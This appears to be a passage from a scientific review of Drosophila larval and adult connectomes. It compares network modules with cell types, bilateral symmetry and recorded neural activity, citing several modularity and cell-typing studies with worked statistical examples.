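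In these simulations, sensory signals usually took three to six steps to reach the descending neurons that project to the nerve cord. Only 12% to 14% of neurons received signals from a single sense, and most of those were close to the sense organs. Signals from different senses enter the brain through fairly separate groups of neurons but mix within a few steps. A module labelled "smell" or "taste" may therefore describe where a signal enters better than how the brain uses it.

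The simulations also showed many loops. For 41% of brain neurons, a signal could return to the neuron from at least one of the neurons it had reached. Winding and colleagues measured how common these loops were in each class, allowing up to five steps in each direction.

| Class of neuron | Share of the neurons reached that can signal back |
|---|---|
| Dopamine neurons of the mushroom body | 57% |
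| Feedback neurons of the mushroom body | 51% |
| Output neurons of the mushroom body | 45% |
| Convergence neurons | 42% |
| Projection neurons | 1.2% |
| Kenyon cells | 0.1% |

The first four classes form interconnected loops, which fits the idea that a larva uses what it has already learned to adjust further learning. But the model treats excitation and inhibition alike, so it doesn't show whether a loop sustains activity or shuts it down. Experiments had confirmed that one five-step pathway works in the larva, but nobody had tested a longer one.

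### Modules within modules

Betzel, Puxeddu and Seguin (2024), in *Hierarchical communities in the larval Drosophila connectome*, partitioned the same brain with a nested block model, which groups the neurons, then treats each group as a single node and groups those, and so on. They sampled 10,000 good partitions, found that these clustered around a single solution, and took the consensus, which has seven levels with 2, 4, 6, 10, 20, 36 and 77 modules.

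To test whether the modules matched known labels, they counted the neurons with each label in each module. Because neighbouring neurons tend to share labels, they compared each count with counts from scrambled label maps that preserved how similar the labels of two neurons are at a given distance apart.

At the ten-module level, the match was good. One module corresponded to the sense of body position, one to pain and mechanical stimuli, and another to vision and taste. Three small, compact modules consisted mostly of interneurons and did not clearly match any sensory or motor function. One of these was rich in Kenyon cells and mushroom body output neurons.

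The results are not fully independent, because the labels overlap. A module full of taste neurons is also full of sensory neurons, and the test counts both as matches. Betzel and colleagues call this a serious statistical barrier. They also found that a method based on modularity gave modules similar to theirs, but their modules agreed only partly with Winding and colleagues' groups.

Some known circuits have much clearer boundaries than others. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, found that the mushroom body, with 231 neurons, has a sharp boundary. For the lateral horn, clustering gives 201 neurons and the anatomists' labels give 445, with 164 in both. For the central complex, which is involved in navigation, clustering gives 77 neurons and the labels give 34, with only ten in both. Silencing the "central complex module" would therefore mostly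 silence neurons that anatomists do not assign to the central complex.

### What it means that 94% of module pairs are assortative

Betzel and colleagues classified every pair of modules by comparing the density of connections inside each module with the density between them. A pair is assortative if the density between the modules is lower than the density inside either one, core-periphery if it is higher than inside one but lower than inside the other, and disassortative if it is higher than inside both. Of all pairs, 94% were assortative, 4% core-periphery and 2% disassortative. A block model can find all three patterns, so this result is better evidence of dense modules than a high $Q$ would be.

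Most connections can run between modules even when every pair of modules is assortative, so the 94% figure is not the share of connections that stay inside a module. Suppose a brain has ten modules of 300 neurons, and each neuron connects to 5% of the neurons in its own module and 1% of those in every other. Every pair of modules is then assortative, but each neuron has about 15 partners inside its module and 27 outside.

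The larva is more modular than this example. Therianos ran the Louvain method on 2,825 of its neurons and got a $Q$ of 0.499, so more than half of the wiring lies inside the modules it found. A rewired network with the same number of connections for each neuron reached only 0.090. The rewiring did not preserve distances between connected neurons, so short wires could account for some of the difference.

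### A rich club around the learning centre

The exceptions to the assortative pattern mostly involve interneurons, which also make up most of the rich club. Betzel and colleagues found that neurons with more than 172 connections, counting inputs and outputs together, connected to each other more densely than in 1,000 random networks with the same numbers of inputs and outputs per neuron. Eight of the ten modules contained members of this club, but most members were in four of them. Kenyon cells and other mushroom body neurons were over-represented in the club.

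Winding and colleagues also found that the main hubs were closely connected to the mushroom body, counting only strong axon-to-dendrite connections that appeared on both sides of the brain. Twenty-six pairs of neurons had at least 20 partners in each direction. Nineteen of these pairs directly received signals from the mushroom body's output neurons or sent signals to the neurons that drive learning. None of the 19 were Kenyon cells.

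The difference probably comes from which synapses count as connections. Betzel and colleagues found that connections between axons were over-represented inside the rich club, and Kenyon cells contact each other's axons. In adult flies these contacts are inhibitory. If that is also true in the larva, part of the rich club consists of neurons that suppress each other, perhaps to keep memories of similar smells distinct. Rich clubs are usually interpreted instead as hubs that pass messages between modules.

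### Simulated paths and what the modules determine

Betzel and colleagues also computed the shortest path between every pair of neurons, which averaged 3.28 steps. Typical paths began with connections inside the first neuron's module, crossed between modules in the middle, and ended inside the target's module. Paths from Kenyon cells instead tended to leave the module on the first step.

These paths were calculated from the wiring, not recorded from signals. A neuron sends its signal to all its partners and does not select the shortest route. Betzel and colleagues also generated 100 artificial networks from their fitted block model, and these showed the same pattern of paths, including the differences between cell types. The pattern therefore follows from the modules and the neurons' numbers of connections, and is not independent evidence that the modules matter for signalling.

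Therianos tested whether that kind of information is enough to predict where activity goes by simulating the larva's wiring with simple model neurons and no fitted parameters for individual cells. When only a few inputs were active, the activity stayed within a fifth of the network, whereas it spread to two thirds in rewired networks that kept each neuron's number of connections. The real network still differed from rewired ones that also kept the number of connections between every pair of cell classes. The strength of the overall response hardly depended on the exact wiring.

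This is close to the shuffling test that would settle the question in the worm, and it suggests that individual connections matter beyond the group-level pattern. But the groups were cell classes, and a partition as fine as Betzel and colleagues' 77 modules might preserve more. Therianos makes no claim about activity in living larvae.

### Comparing the two halves of the brain

All of these results come from one animal, but its brain has two halves that should be nearly the same. In *Generative network modeling reveals quantitative definitions of bilateral symmetry*, Pedigo, Powell and colleagues (2023) compared the connections within the left half with those within the right, using 1,506 neurons from each. They grouped the neurons by Winding and colleagues' cell classes in a block model and tested whether each class connected to each other class at the same rate on both sides.

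The left half had only 93% as many connections as the right. Of the 285 connection rates tested from one class to another, seven differed significantly between the halves, all higher on the right. After adjustment for the overall difference, only the rates from Kenyon cells to convergence neurons and from Kenyon cells to the mushroom body's output neurons still differed significantly. With the Kenyon cells removed, no adjusted rate did. It is unclear whether the right half really had more connections or the tracing missed more on the left.

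Chance differences between the two halves of the brain probably contribute little to the coarse modules. Kenyon cells are an exception, because they belong to the module with the sharpest boundary but have the least symmetrical connection rates. Other studies suggest that some of their inputs are random. A module can apparently have a clear boundary even when much of its internal wiring varies.

Small modules may be less reliable because about two thirds of the larva's connections consist of only one or two synapses, and Betzel and colleagues' graph includes nearly all of the connections. When Winding and colleagues proofread ten randomly chosen neurons again, 74% of their connections stayed the same, and most of the others gained synapses. Pedigo and colleagues found that the two halves of the brain became more alike as they removed weak connections, especially when they judged strength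 by a connection's share of the receiving neuron's input. When they kept only the strongest 60% of connections, even the overall connection densities of the two halves no longer differed significantly.

These comparisons can't show how much modules vary between animals, because both halves share the same genes, age and history, and the same team traced them. The comparisons also use classes defined in advance. A more direct test would partition each half separately and calculate the adjusted Rand index between the two partitions. This is possible because 93% of brain neurons have an identified partner on the other side. Winding and colleagues' groups can't be used for this test, because their method averaged the two sides before clustering.

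### Predictions nobody has tested

The larva's modules match known anatomy, which is the lowest standard, more convincingly than the worm's do. But biologists already knew many of the labels that the modules matched, and some of those labels came from the wiring. We could learn more from the groups whose neurons have no known function and from the interneuron modules that match no sense or movement.

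No published experiment appears to have tested a prediction from these modules in a living larva. Kyllmann and Keesey describe clustering as a way to generate hypotheses for experiments, but their examples come from adult flies.

Experiments on living larvae have instead targeted particular neurons. For example, activating or inhibiting MBON-m1, an output neuron of the mushroom body, shifts the larva between approach and avoidance. Winding and colleagues' most testable new proposal also concerns particular neurons. Stimulating a descending neuron called PDM-DN makes a larva stop, and stimulating others called MDN makes it back up. In the map, PDM-DN contacts a neuron that ascends from the nerve cord to the brain, and that neuron contacts MDN. Larvae often stop and then back up, so the ascending neuron may help link the two actions. Silencing it would test this directly, and the prediction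 does not depend on dividing the map into modules.

A comparable test of the modules would activate descending neurons of unknown function from the same group and see whether they produce more similar movements than neurons from different groups whose axons reach the same part of the nerve cord. The main obstacle is that researchers have genetic tools to target only a small fraction of the larva's descending neurons.

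## The adult fly brain: modules or cell types as the unit

The adult fly's brain has about 46 times as many neurons as the larva's, so researchers have to simplify its wiring diagram before they can reason about it. They can divide the neurons into modules, as in the worm and the larva, or sort them into cell types, which are classes of neurons with similar shapes and connections. The two groupings can be very different, because neurons of the same type often don't connect to each other.

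Modules were a natural unit for earlier, coarser maps. *Network depth* (2019) describes a fly network with only 49 nodes, most of them brain regions. The network divides into five modules. Four correspond to different senses, and the fifth is a "pre-motor centre" that links vision with movement. Neuron-level maps let researchers look for modules within those regions.

### From eight modules to thousands

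Kunin and colleagues analysed 21,733 neurons from the hemibrain, the map of about half the central brain. They found modules of different sizes by adjusting $\chi$, the power in the density-weighted version of $Q$ described earlier. Edges are weighted by synapse count, so density here means the average number of synapses per pair of neurons in the module. At $\chi=0$ the score is ordinary modularity, and raising $\chi$ favours smaller, denser modules.

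| $\chi$ | Modules | Average size, excluding single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2,717 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 175 | 277 |
| 0.25 | 440 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 1,485 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 3,076 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 4,421 | 5.1 |

The module counts can be misleading. At $\chi=0.1$, for example, the average module size of 277 is possible only if 97 of the 175 modules are single neurons.

Several of the eight largest modules match familiar parts of the brain. One is the mushroom body. Another contains 90% of the neurons with synapses in the fan-shaped body, a layered structure involved in navigation and arousal. A third combines the antennal lobe, where smell signals enter the brain, with the lateral horn and a neighbouring region. The smallest module has 88 neurons from a visual area that was only partly imaged, so its boundary partly reflects where the imaging stopped.

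At finer settings, the fan-shaped body splits into layers. At $\chi=0.1$ it forms four modules, which roughly match layers 1, 2, 3–6 and 7–9 of the nine that anatomists had drawn by hand. At $\chi=0.5$ the method distinguishes seven layers, though each consists of several modules. The modules found at higher settings mostly nest inside the original eight, with an average of at least 85% of a module lying within one of them.

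Kunin and colleagues also measured how mixed the cell types in each module were, using Shannon entropy. A module's entropy is 0 bits if all its neurons are of one type and 2 bits if it contains four types in equal numbers. They then shuffled the type labels among the neurons 100 times. The larger modules had significantly lower entropy than in the shuffled data, so their types were less mixed than expected by chance. At settings above $\chi=0$, modules of at least 100 neurons also held on average 80% to 90% of the members of each type they contained, compared with about 40% for modules of all sizes.

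These results show that types and modules are related, but the shuffling is a weak test. Neurons of the same type usually lie close together, and the shuffle scatters the labels across the whole volume, so modules that were only clusters of neighbours would pass it too. Betzel and colleagues used a stricter test in the larva, which accounted for distance.

### Modules from a random walk

In *Modularity, Hierarchical Flows and Symmetry of the Drosophila Connectome*, Grindrod, Lambiotte and Sahasrabuddhe (2024) grouped neurons by flow instead of density. They ran Infomap, which finds groups that a random walker seldom leaves, on 32,272 neurons in the central part of Dorkenwald and colleagues' whole-brain map. They kept the direction of each connection but not its synapse count. Infomap found 67 modules, and they studied the 21 in which the walker spent more than 1% of its time each. These 21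 contain 90% of the neurons.

Many of the modules stretch across large parts of the brain. When Grindrod and colleagues divided the same neurons into 21 clusters by position alone, the clusters and the modules had an adjusted mutual information of only 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical partitions and about 0 means chance agreement.

Infomap does not use information about position, yet the modules are symmetrical. Fifteen of the 21 resemble their own mirror image more than that of any other module, and the other six form three left-right pairs. Tracing errors would usually differ between the two sides, so the symmetry suggests that the modules do not come from such errors. It is weaker evidence that they are the right modules, because almost any sensible method should divide a symmetrical brain symmetrically.

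The modules can also be ranked so that connections tend to run from "broadcaster" modules to "integrator" modules, more consistently than they would if their directions were random. But the walk treats inhibition like excitation and follows one connection at a time, whereas a neuron signals to all its partners at once. Grindrod and colleagues left a comparison with the neurons' biological characteristics to future work, so it is unclear how these modules relate to cell types.

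### Why modularity misses some cell types

Suppose four A cells each connect to all four B cells, and there are no other connections. The A cells have identical partners, and so do the B cells, so a biologist would probably call them two types. Ignoring direction, the network has 16 edges and every cell has four. A module with $a$ A cells and $b$ B cells contributes

$$\frac{ab}{16}-\frac{\left(4(a+b)\right)^2}{4\times16^2}=-\frac{(a-b)^2}{64}$$

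to $Q$, so no module can contribute more than 0. A partition reaches the maximum of 0 whenever each of its modules has as many A cells as B cells, for example with all eight cells together or in four A–B pairs. Separating A from B gives $-0.5$, the lowest score of any partition. Using the directed version of $Q$ doesn't help, because it gives every partition exactly 0.

A block model separates the two types easily. With one group, the best-fitting connection probability is 16/28 and the log-likelihood is −19.1. With two groups, A and B cells always connect to each other and never to their own kind, so the fit is perfect, with a log-likelihood of 0. Under the criterion that Pavlovic and colleagues used for the worm, the penalty for the second group is only 4.4, so two groups score better than one.

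A real example is in the fan-shaped body, where cells of the types hDK and PFGs connect strongly to each other but only sparsely and weakly to their own type. At $\chi=0.5$, Kunin and colleagues' method put all 31 hDK cells and all 18 PFGs cells in one module, along with 14 cells of four other types. At $\chi=1$ this module broke into small groups that followed the columns of the fan-shaped body, but the two types were still not separated, since most groups had one or two PFGs cells and a few hDK cells.

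Those small groups still contain information that the types leave out. This is clearest in the visual pathway, where the types show that MC61 cells connect to TuBu cells, but not which MC61 cells connect to which TuBu cell. Each module at $\chi=0.75$ typically has one or two TuBu cells that receive input from all of its MC61 cells, and the modules tile the area in a regular pattern. Each tile plausibly handles a patch of the visual field, but the hemibrain does not include enough of the visual system to check.

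### How researchers assign types

Biologists also sort neurons by ancestry. Most neurons in the fly's central brain descend from about 120 stem cells on each side. Each stem cell usually produces two sets of neurons, called hemilineages. Neurons in the same hemilineage send their fibres out in one bundle and usually release the same fast-acting transmitter. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) traced 88% of the central brain's neurons to a hemilineage. Two neurons with similar connections but different ancestry would not count as the same type.

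To find cell types, Schlegel and colleagues first tested whether the hemibrain's types also appeared in Dorkenwald and colleagues' whole brain, which came from a different female. The hemibrain team had proposed 5,235 types based on shape. Schlegel and colleagues used a program to score how similar two neurons' shapes were, then checked the candidate matches by eye. They expected about 99% of the hemibrain's neurons to have a similar-looking neuron in the whole brain, but they found only 56% of the types unchanged and another 13% after merging or splitting them. They could not find 32% of the types.

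The hemibrain team had also split some cell types further because the cells within them had different connections. Only 14% of those connection-based types reappeared in the second brain. Modules may have the same problem, since most published modules are based on the wiring of a single animal.

Schlegel and colleagues therefore proposed redefining a cell type as a group of neurons that are each more similar to neurons in another brain than to any other neuron in their own. They clustered neurons from the hemibrain and both sides of the whole brain together, then looked for the smallest clusters with roughly equal numbers from each of the three half-brains. For example, the type AOTU063 has six similar-looking cells in each half-brain. Clustering these cells by their connections split them into two groups, each with equal numbers from every half-brain, so AOTU063 is probably two types.

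Unlike $\chi$, this definition specifies how finely to divide the neurons. The right scale is the finest one that recurs in every half-brain. Types therefore cannot capture real features found in only one individual.

*Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorted about 38,500 neurons of the right optic lobe into 227 types. The team described each neuron by 454 numbers, the counts of its synapses onto and from each type, and put neurons with similar counts in the same type. Because the counts depend on the types, they started with types based on the neurons' shapes and recalculated the counts after each round of splitting and merging types. Almost every neuron's counts ended up closest to those of its own type, and on average a combination of five partner types was enough to identify a type.

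Grouping neurons by cell type can greatly simplify a description of the wiring. The fly's eye has roughly 800 units, whose light-sensing cells contact about 800 L1 cells, which contact about 800 Mi1 cells. Two rules about which cell type contacts which describe all of these connections.

Berg and colleagues extended the approach to the male's brain and nerve cord, building on *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, which catalogued the neurons in the male's right optic lobe.

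| Data set | Neurons | Types | Agreement with other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female half-brain | about 25,000 | 5,235 by shape | Schlegel and colleagues found 68% again, some after merging or splitting |
| Female whole brain | 139,255 | 8,453 | Berg and colleagues revised the types of about 4% of neurons |
| Right optic lobe of the same female | about 38,500 | 227 | – |
| Male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 11,691 | 97.5% of neurons match a type in another data set |

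Berg and colleagues take the 4% as a sign that type definitions are converging, since matching the hemibrain to the whole female brain had required revising over 44% of types. But the 4% is a share of neurons and the 44% is a share of types, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

### How alike the types are in different brains

Schlegel and colleagues used the types they had matched to compare the three half-brains. About one type in six had a different number of cells on the left and right of the same brain, and one in three differed between brains. The differences were usually small, but not for Kenyon cells, which number 1,917 in the hemibrain and nearly 2,600 on each side of the whole brain.

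About 53% of the connections from one type to another in the hemibrain also appeared in the whole brain. Connections with more than ten synapses had a better than 90% chance of appearing in the other half-brains. They make up 16% of all connections but contain 79% of the synapses. A connection with 30 synapses in the hemibrain had 29 on average in the whole brain, but a quarter of such connections had fewer than 13.

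These comparisons may make cell types look more consistent across flies than they are, because they leave out the third of hemibrain types that Schlegel and colleagues couldn't match. But they may also understate how alike flies are. In a simulation, errors in tracing and synapse detection could by themselves produce differences of up to about 30% in the strength of a connection. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) finds that, in the circuit that tracks the fly's heading, reconstructions of the same fly can differ about as much as reconstructions of different flies.

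### Statistics for the whole network

Researchers can also describe a brain's wiring without dividing it into groups. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted the patterns that pairs and trios of neurons form in the whole female brain, and compared 78 anatomical regions. According to their preprint, *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, about 30% of the neurons, some 40,000 cells, belong to a rich club. The worm's rich club has 15 of its 188 head neurons. Because the fly's club is so large, we learn little about a neuron from its membership. Lin and colleagues picked out some members that may integrate signals from many neurons or broadcast them to many others.

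Corradini, Parlapiano and colleagues (2026) compared the adult's network with the larva's. The adult has far more neurons, each with fewer partners on average, but the average shortest path between two neurons is about the same length. This is useful to know, but it doesn't help researchers choose which neurons to study.

### What types make possible

Cell types let researchers find the same neurons in another animal. Berg and colleagues compared the male's brain with the female's by matching their types, and found 7,205 types that are alike in both sexes. Another 114 appear in both but differ between the sexes, 262 appear only in males and 69 only in females. Comparing modules this way would first require working out which module in one brain corresponds to which in the other.

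Cell types also connect the map to experiments. Schlegel and colleagues linked most of their types to published research through an online database, and in many cases to genetic tools for labelling or manipulating the cells. Experimenters can use such tools to activate or silence cells of a given type in a living fly.

Cell types also help modelers, because neurons of the same type can share parameters. Schlegel and colleagues cite a successful model of large parts of the fly's visual system that needed only 734 free parameters.

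### Modules among the inputs to an egg-laying neuron

Modules are most attractive where most of the neurons are unfamiliar. *The Oviposition Inhibitory Neuron is a Potential Hub of Multi-Circuit Integration* (Weber-Langstaff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) examines oviIN, a neuron that inhibits the cells that trigger egg-laying. A female weighs taste, firmness and other cues when choosing where to lay, but nobody knows how most of that information reaches the egg-laying circuit. The right oviIN receives input from 536 cell types, counting only connections of at least three synapses. That is more than any other neuron in the hemibrain, and most of these types are uncharacterised.

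Weber-Langstaff and colleagues used Kunin and colleagues' algorithm at $\chi=0$ to divide all 1,832 neurons that contact the right oviIN into seven modules of 199 to 347 neurons. Every module contains at least one of the 18 cell types that contact oviIN strongly and have it as their main target. The team suggests that the modules are parallel pathways that bring different information to oviIN. For example, one includes neurons linked to female aggression, and another neurons from the body's daily clock.

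The modules also suggest routes from the fan-shaped body to oviIN. FS1A cells, which carry signals out of the fan-shaped body, provide oviIN's strongest input. They share a module with three uncharacterised types, SMP386, SMP153 and SMP007, which receive input from the fan-shaped body and also connect strongly to oviIN. Information could therefore reach oviIN both directly from FS1A cells and through the other three types, which might process it on the way.

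The evidence for separate pathways is mixed. Neurons in the same module receive more similar input from the rest of the brain than neurons with shuffled module labels do, and the team measured this without the connections used to find the modules. But neighbouring neurons could show the same similarity. Thirty repeated runs gave largely the same modules, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.89. Jaccard similarity is the fraction of neuron pairs grouped together in at least one of two partitions that are grouped together in both. The similarity between these modules and those for the whole hemibrain was below 0.2 at every setting.

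The cell types FS1A and SMP386, for example, are in the same module among oviIN's inputs but in different modules when the analysis covers the whole hemibrain, because each connects more densely to neurons in its own region. A neuron's module therefore depends on which other neurons are in the analysis. Some cell types are also split between modules, such as SMP007, which has three cells in one module and one in another.

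Weber-Langstaff and colleagues say they have not identified complete or even partial circuits, and present the modules as a starting point. An experiment could activate input types that make similar numbers of synapses onto oviIN and test whether types from the same module have more similar effects on egg-laying than types from different modules.

### Modules as a summary of many types

The best argument for modules is that there are too many cell types. In the visual system, 38,500 neurons can be reduced to 227 types because the same circuit repeats hundreds of times. Outside it, there are only about seven neurons per type on average, counting both sides of the brain. Among the types that Schlegel and colleagues matched between brains, 59% had just one cell on each side. A wiring diagram of all 8,453 types is far too large to read, and a few dozen modules could show which types work together.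 Kunin and colleagues' larger modules would suit this purpose because they contain most of the members of their types.

But a connectome can also be summarised without dense modules. Grouping neurons by simple anatomical classes shows, for instance, that 55% of the central brain's synaptic input comes from the visual system and only 18% directly from sensory neurons. Matsliah and colleagues grouped their 227 types by how similar their connections are, then used the groups to propose subsystems for motion, objects and colour. This method can group two types that never contact each other, and it does not split any type between groups.

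For each neuron that runs between the male fly's brain and nerve cord, Berg and colleagues calculated how much signal could pass through it from each sense to each group of muscles, then clustered neurons with similar results. The clusters often matched the behaviours that experiments had already linked to particular cell types.

Neurons in the same cluster need not work together. One of these clusters contains two descending types, DNb07 and DNp63, which carry signals about smell and vision towards the same muscles. But DNb07 makes inhibitory synapses on the axons of DNp63, so Berg and colleagues suggest that the two oppose each other. Genetic tools can already target both types, so an experimenter could activate DNb07 and check whether it blocks the movements that DNp63 produces.

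## The adult fly brain: wiring compared with recorded activity

Researchers defined the adult fly's modules and cell types largely from its wiring, so they still have to check whether neurons that the wiring groups together are also active together. In the worm, they could stimulate named neurons one at a time and record activity in the rest of the head, but this is far harder in the fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Whole-brain recordings from flies often measure the average activity of blocks of tissue, each containing branches of many neurons. The wiring agrees well with these averages, but how well it agrees with the responses of individual cells depends on which response researchers measure.

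### Regions with more connections are more active together

In 2021, Max Turner, Kevin Mann and Thomas Clandinin compared the hemibrain with calcium recordings from the central brains of living flies at rest, without a controlled stimulus. The microscope scanned the tissue about 1.2 times a second, according to Turner's 2020 dataset, *Drosophila central brain connectivity*.

For any two regions, functional connectivity is the correlation between their average signals over time. The wiring between them consists of neurons that receive synapses in one region and make synapses in the other. *Functional connectivity, structural connectivity, and inter-individual variability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Okuno, Woodward and colleagues, 2025) measures this wiring in two ways, by counting the neurons and by counting their synapses. Because many fly neurons have inputs and outputs in the same places,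 one neuron can link two regions in both directions.

Okuno and colleagues report that Turner's team found a correlation of 0.74 between wiring and activity across 37 regions. Pairs of regions with stronger connections tended to have more similar activity, and a straight-line fit would account for a little over half of the variation between pairs ($0.74^2=0.55$).

Wiring matched activity closely in some regions and loosely in others. The mushroom body and the central complex shared more activity with other regions than their direct connections predicted, and the mushroom body's correlations depended more on indirect connections. A correlation does not show whether activity spread from one region to another through a third or whether the third region drove both. Knowing which region became active first would help, but fast signals cross a synapse within tens of milliseconds (Kinger, Bertram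 and colleagues, 2026, *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*), and a microscope that takes about 0.8 seconds per scan is too slow to show the order.

### Why averages agree better than single neurons

Averaging removes noise that can hide the relationship in single cells. Suppose each neuron's activity is the sum of a signal shared across its region and a private fluctuation that is independent of every other neuron's. Let $v$ be the variance of the private part divided by the variance of the shared part, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the shared signals of two regions. If we average $n$ neurons from each region, the two averages have a correlation of

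$$r_n=\frac{\rho}{1+v/n}.$$

With $\rho=0.8$ and $v=9$, two single neurons have a correlation of 0.08, while averages of 1,000 neurons in each region have a correlation of 0.79. In a recording with 100 independent time points, chance typically shifts a measured correlation by about 0.1. Such a recording would clearly show the relationship between the regions, but the correlation between the two neurons would be indistinguishable from chance.

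Averaging also makes the wiring data more reliable. The number of synapses in a single connection varies a good deal between flies, and many of these differences should cancel out when summed over thousands of neurons.

A regional total can't show which neurons connect to which. Suppose two regions each have 100 neurons that respond to light and 100 that respond to smell. The light neurons in one region might connect to the light neurons in the other, and the smell neurons to the smell neurons. Or light neurons might connect to smell neurons, and smell neurons to light neurons. The total number of connections would be the same, but the two circuits would do very different things.

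Okuno and colleagues compared the hemibrain's wiring with the average activity of eight flies, using recordings released by Brezovec and colleagues. They measured the effect of scale by dividing the fly's central brain into different numbers of blocks.

| Number of regions | Fly, correlation between wiring and activity | Other species |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.66 (humans, 66 regions) |
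| About 1,000 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.54 (humans, 998 regions) |
| About 10,000 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.38 (marmosets, 9,862 small blocks) |

In the fly, the agreement between wiring and activity fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of blocks. The species figures are not strictly comparable, because the human wiring came from brain scans and the marmoset wiring from tracers, but the gap between species at a given scale is smaller than the drop within the fly from 50 blocks to 10,000. Turner, Mann and Clandinin had noticed striking similarities between the fly's networks and those of mammalian cortex, and suggested that general principles might explain them. Some of the similarity in how well wiring matches activity may come from measuring each brain in large blocks.

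Okuno and colleagues divided the brain into blocks in two ways, by clustering points with similar connections and by clustering points by distance alone. The first method gave blocks shaped much like the anatomical regions. With about 50 blocks, both methods gave correlations of at least 0.71 between wiring and activity, so a correlation that high does not show that the boundaries between regions matter. Neighbouring pieces of tissue are likely to be both well connected and active together wherever the boundaries lie.

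For blocks drawn by distance, blurring the recordings over a radius of about 50 micrometres improved the agreement between wiring and activity. Okuno and colleagues take this as a sign that activity patterns differ between flies, since blurring evens out small differences. But blurring also mixes the signals of neighbours, making their activity look more alike. Because neighbours tend to be well connected, this could raise the agreement even if the flies did not differ.

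The balance of excitation and inhibition also seems to matter. Across regions, activity matched wiring better where more of the output was acetylcholine (a correlation of 0.39) and slightly worse where more was GABA (−0.25), probably because counting connections doesn't distinguish inhibition from excitation.

The journal *eLife* judged the evidence for the overall claims inadequate because the methods did not adequately account for neurotransmitters and the network analysis had technical problems. These criticisms apply most to a more ambitious claim, that neurons with intermixed inputs and outputs contribute especially strongly to functional connectivity. The decline with the number of blocks is a simpler measurement, and the human figures show the same trend.

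### Predicting the responses of single visual cells

Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, tested the wiring at a much finer scale. They recorded the visual responses of roughly 500 fly cells, covering 43 cell types, to random patterns in blue and ultraviolet light and to a screen that flickered at four speeds. The wiring maps came from other flies, so they identified the type of each recorded cell and looked up that type's connections in the maps.

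The wiring predicted some properties well, including orientation tuning, which is a preference for edges at a particular angle. *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025) also lists direction of motion and colour among the successes. But the wiring was surprisingly poor at predicting the size of a cell's receptive field, the patch of the visual field to which it responds. The area covered by a cell's branches did not predict the size of this patch, though one might expect a cell with wider branches to respond to a wider patch.

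The "infrequent strong connections" in the title are the few inputs that each make many synapses onto a cell. Currier and Clandinin found that these inputs respond more similarly to each other than expected by chance and have a disproportionately large effect on the receiving cell.

Suppose a cell receives 60 synapses from three neighbouring cells and 40 from twenty cells scattered over a wide area. A prediction based on all 23 input cells would be a wide receptive field, but if the three strong inputs dominate, the real field will be narrow.

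Modularity adds up synapses, so ten connections of three synapses count as much as one connection of thirty. If strong connections have more than their share of influence, a partition weighted by synapse count gives them too little weight, and one that ignores the counts, such as Grindrod and colleagues', gives them even less. Researchers could test whether this matters by giving strong connections extra weight, partitioning the visual system again, and checking whether cell types in the same module then respond more alike.

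The preprint of *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* covered 91 cell types and concluded that responses predict wiring better than wiring predicts responses. This could happen if types with similar responses usually have similar wiring, but types with similar wiring often respond differently. The abstract of the published version covers 43 types and omits this conclusion, so the conclusion is best treated cautiously.

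Simulations that follow longer routes from the eye, rather than only direct inputs, can predict some response properties well. The model of Xie, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses*, had an average correlation of 0.84 with measured responses to light turning on or off.

### Clusters in the activity itself

*Prominent involvement of acetylcholine dynamics in stable olfactory representation* looked for modules directly in recordings of individual regions of the fly's brain. The microscope divides the tissue into small volumes called voxels. For each region, the team calculated the correlation between every pair of voxels over 180 trials, kept the strongest 30% as edges and ran the Louvain method. The team analysed calcium and acetylcholine release separately.

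Keeping a fixed 30% of the correlations gives every region a dense graph, even if its activity has no real structure, so these clusters need to be compared with those from scrambled recordings.

These clusters are groups of voxels, so they do not test whether the neurons in a wiring module are active together. A neuron passes through many voxels, each of which can contain branches of many other neurons. An adjusted Rand index can't compare the clusters with the modules because it requires the same nodes in both partitions.

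Comparing wiring with activity neuron by neuron would require recordings that separate neurons over a large part of the brain and a way to find each recorded neuron in the wiring diagram. Software can align a recorded fly brain with a reference brain to within about 10 micrometres. That is precise enough to identify a region, but fine branches of many neurons can lie within the same 10 micrometres. Researchers could use genetic labels to identify cell types, or record from a brain and then map its wiring with an electron microscope, as Bae and colleagues did for a block of mouse visual cortex. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* explains that the difficulty of measuring connections and function in the same neurons has long held back tests of how the two relate. As in the worm, any agreement between wiring and activity would also need a baseline, such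 as how well activity partitions from two separate groups of flies match.

### How much of the difference from the worm is real

The wiring seems to match activity better in the fly than in the worm, but much of the difference comes from how researchers made the comparisons. The worm studies compared single neurons, while the fly studies compared 37 brain regions. The hemibrain has about 25,000 neurons, so an average region has several hundred even if we assign each neuron to only one. Researchers could use existing data to average the worm's 188 head neurons into blocks of neighbours and measure the agreement again. If the agreement rose towards the fly's level, averaging would explain much of the contrast.

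Researchers can stimulate neurons in flies too, so the use of resting activity in the fly and stimulation in the worm is also a choice of method. *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex* (Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman, 2018) used light to activate one cell type while recording calcium in another, and used drugs to help interpret the responses. It tested 70 pairs of cell types, far fewer than the 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm study, and found many inputs to the central complex but only a few output channels. Most earlier models of the region had assumed that two neurons were connected if they overlapped in light-microscope images.

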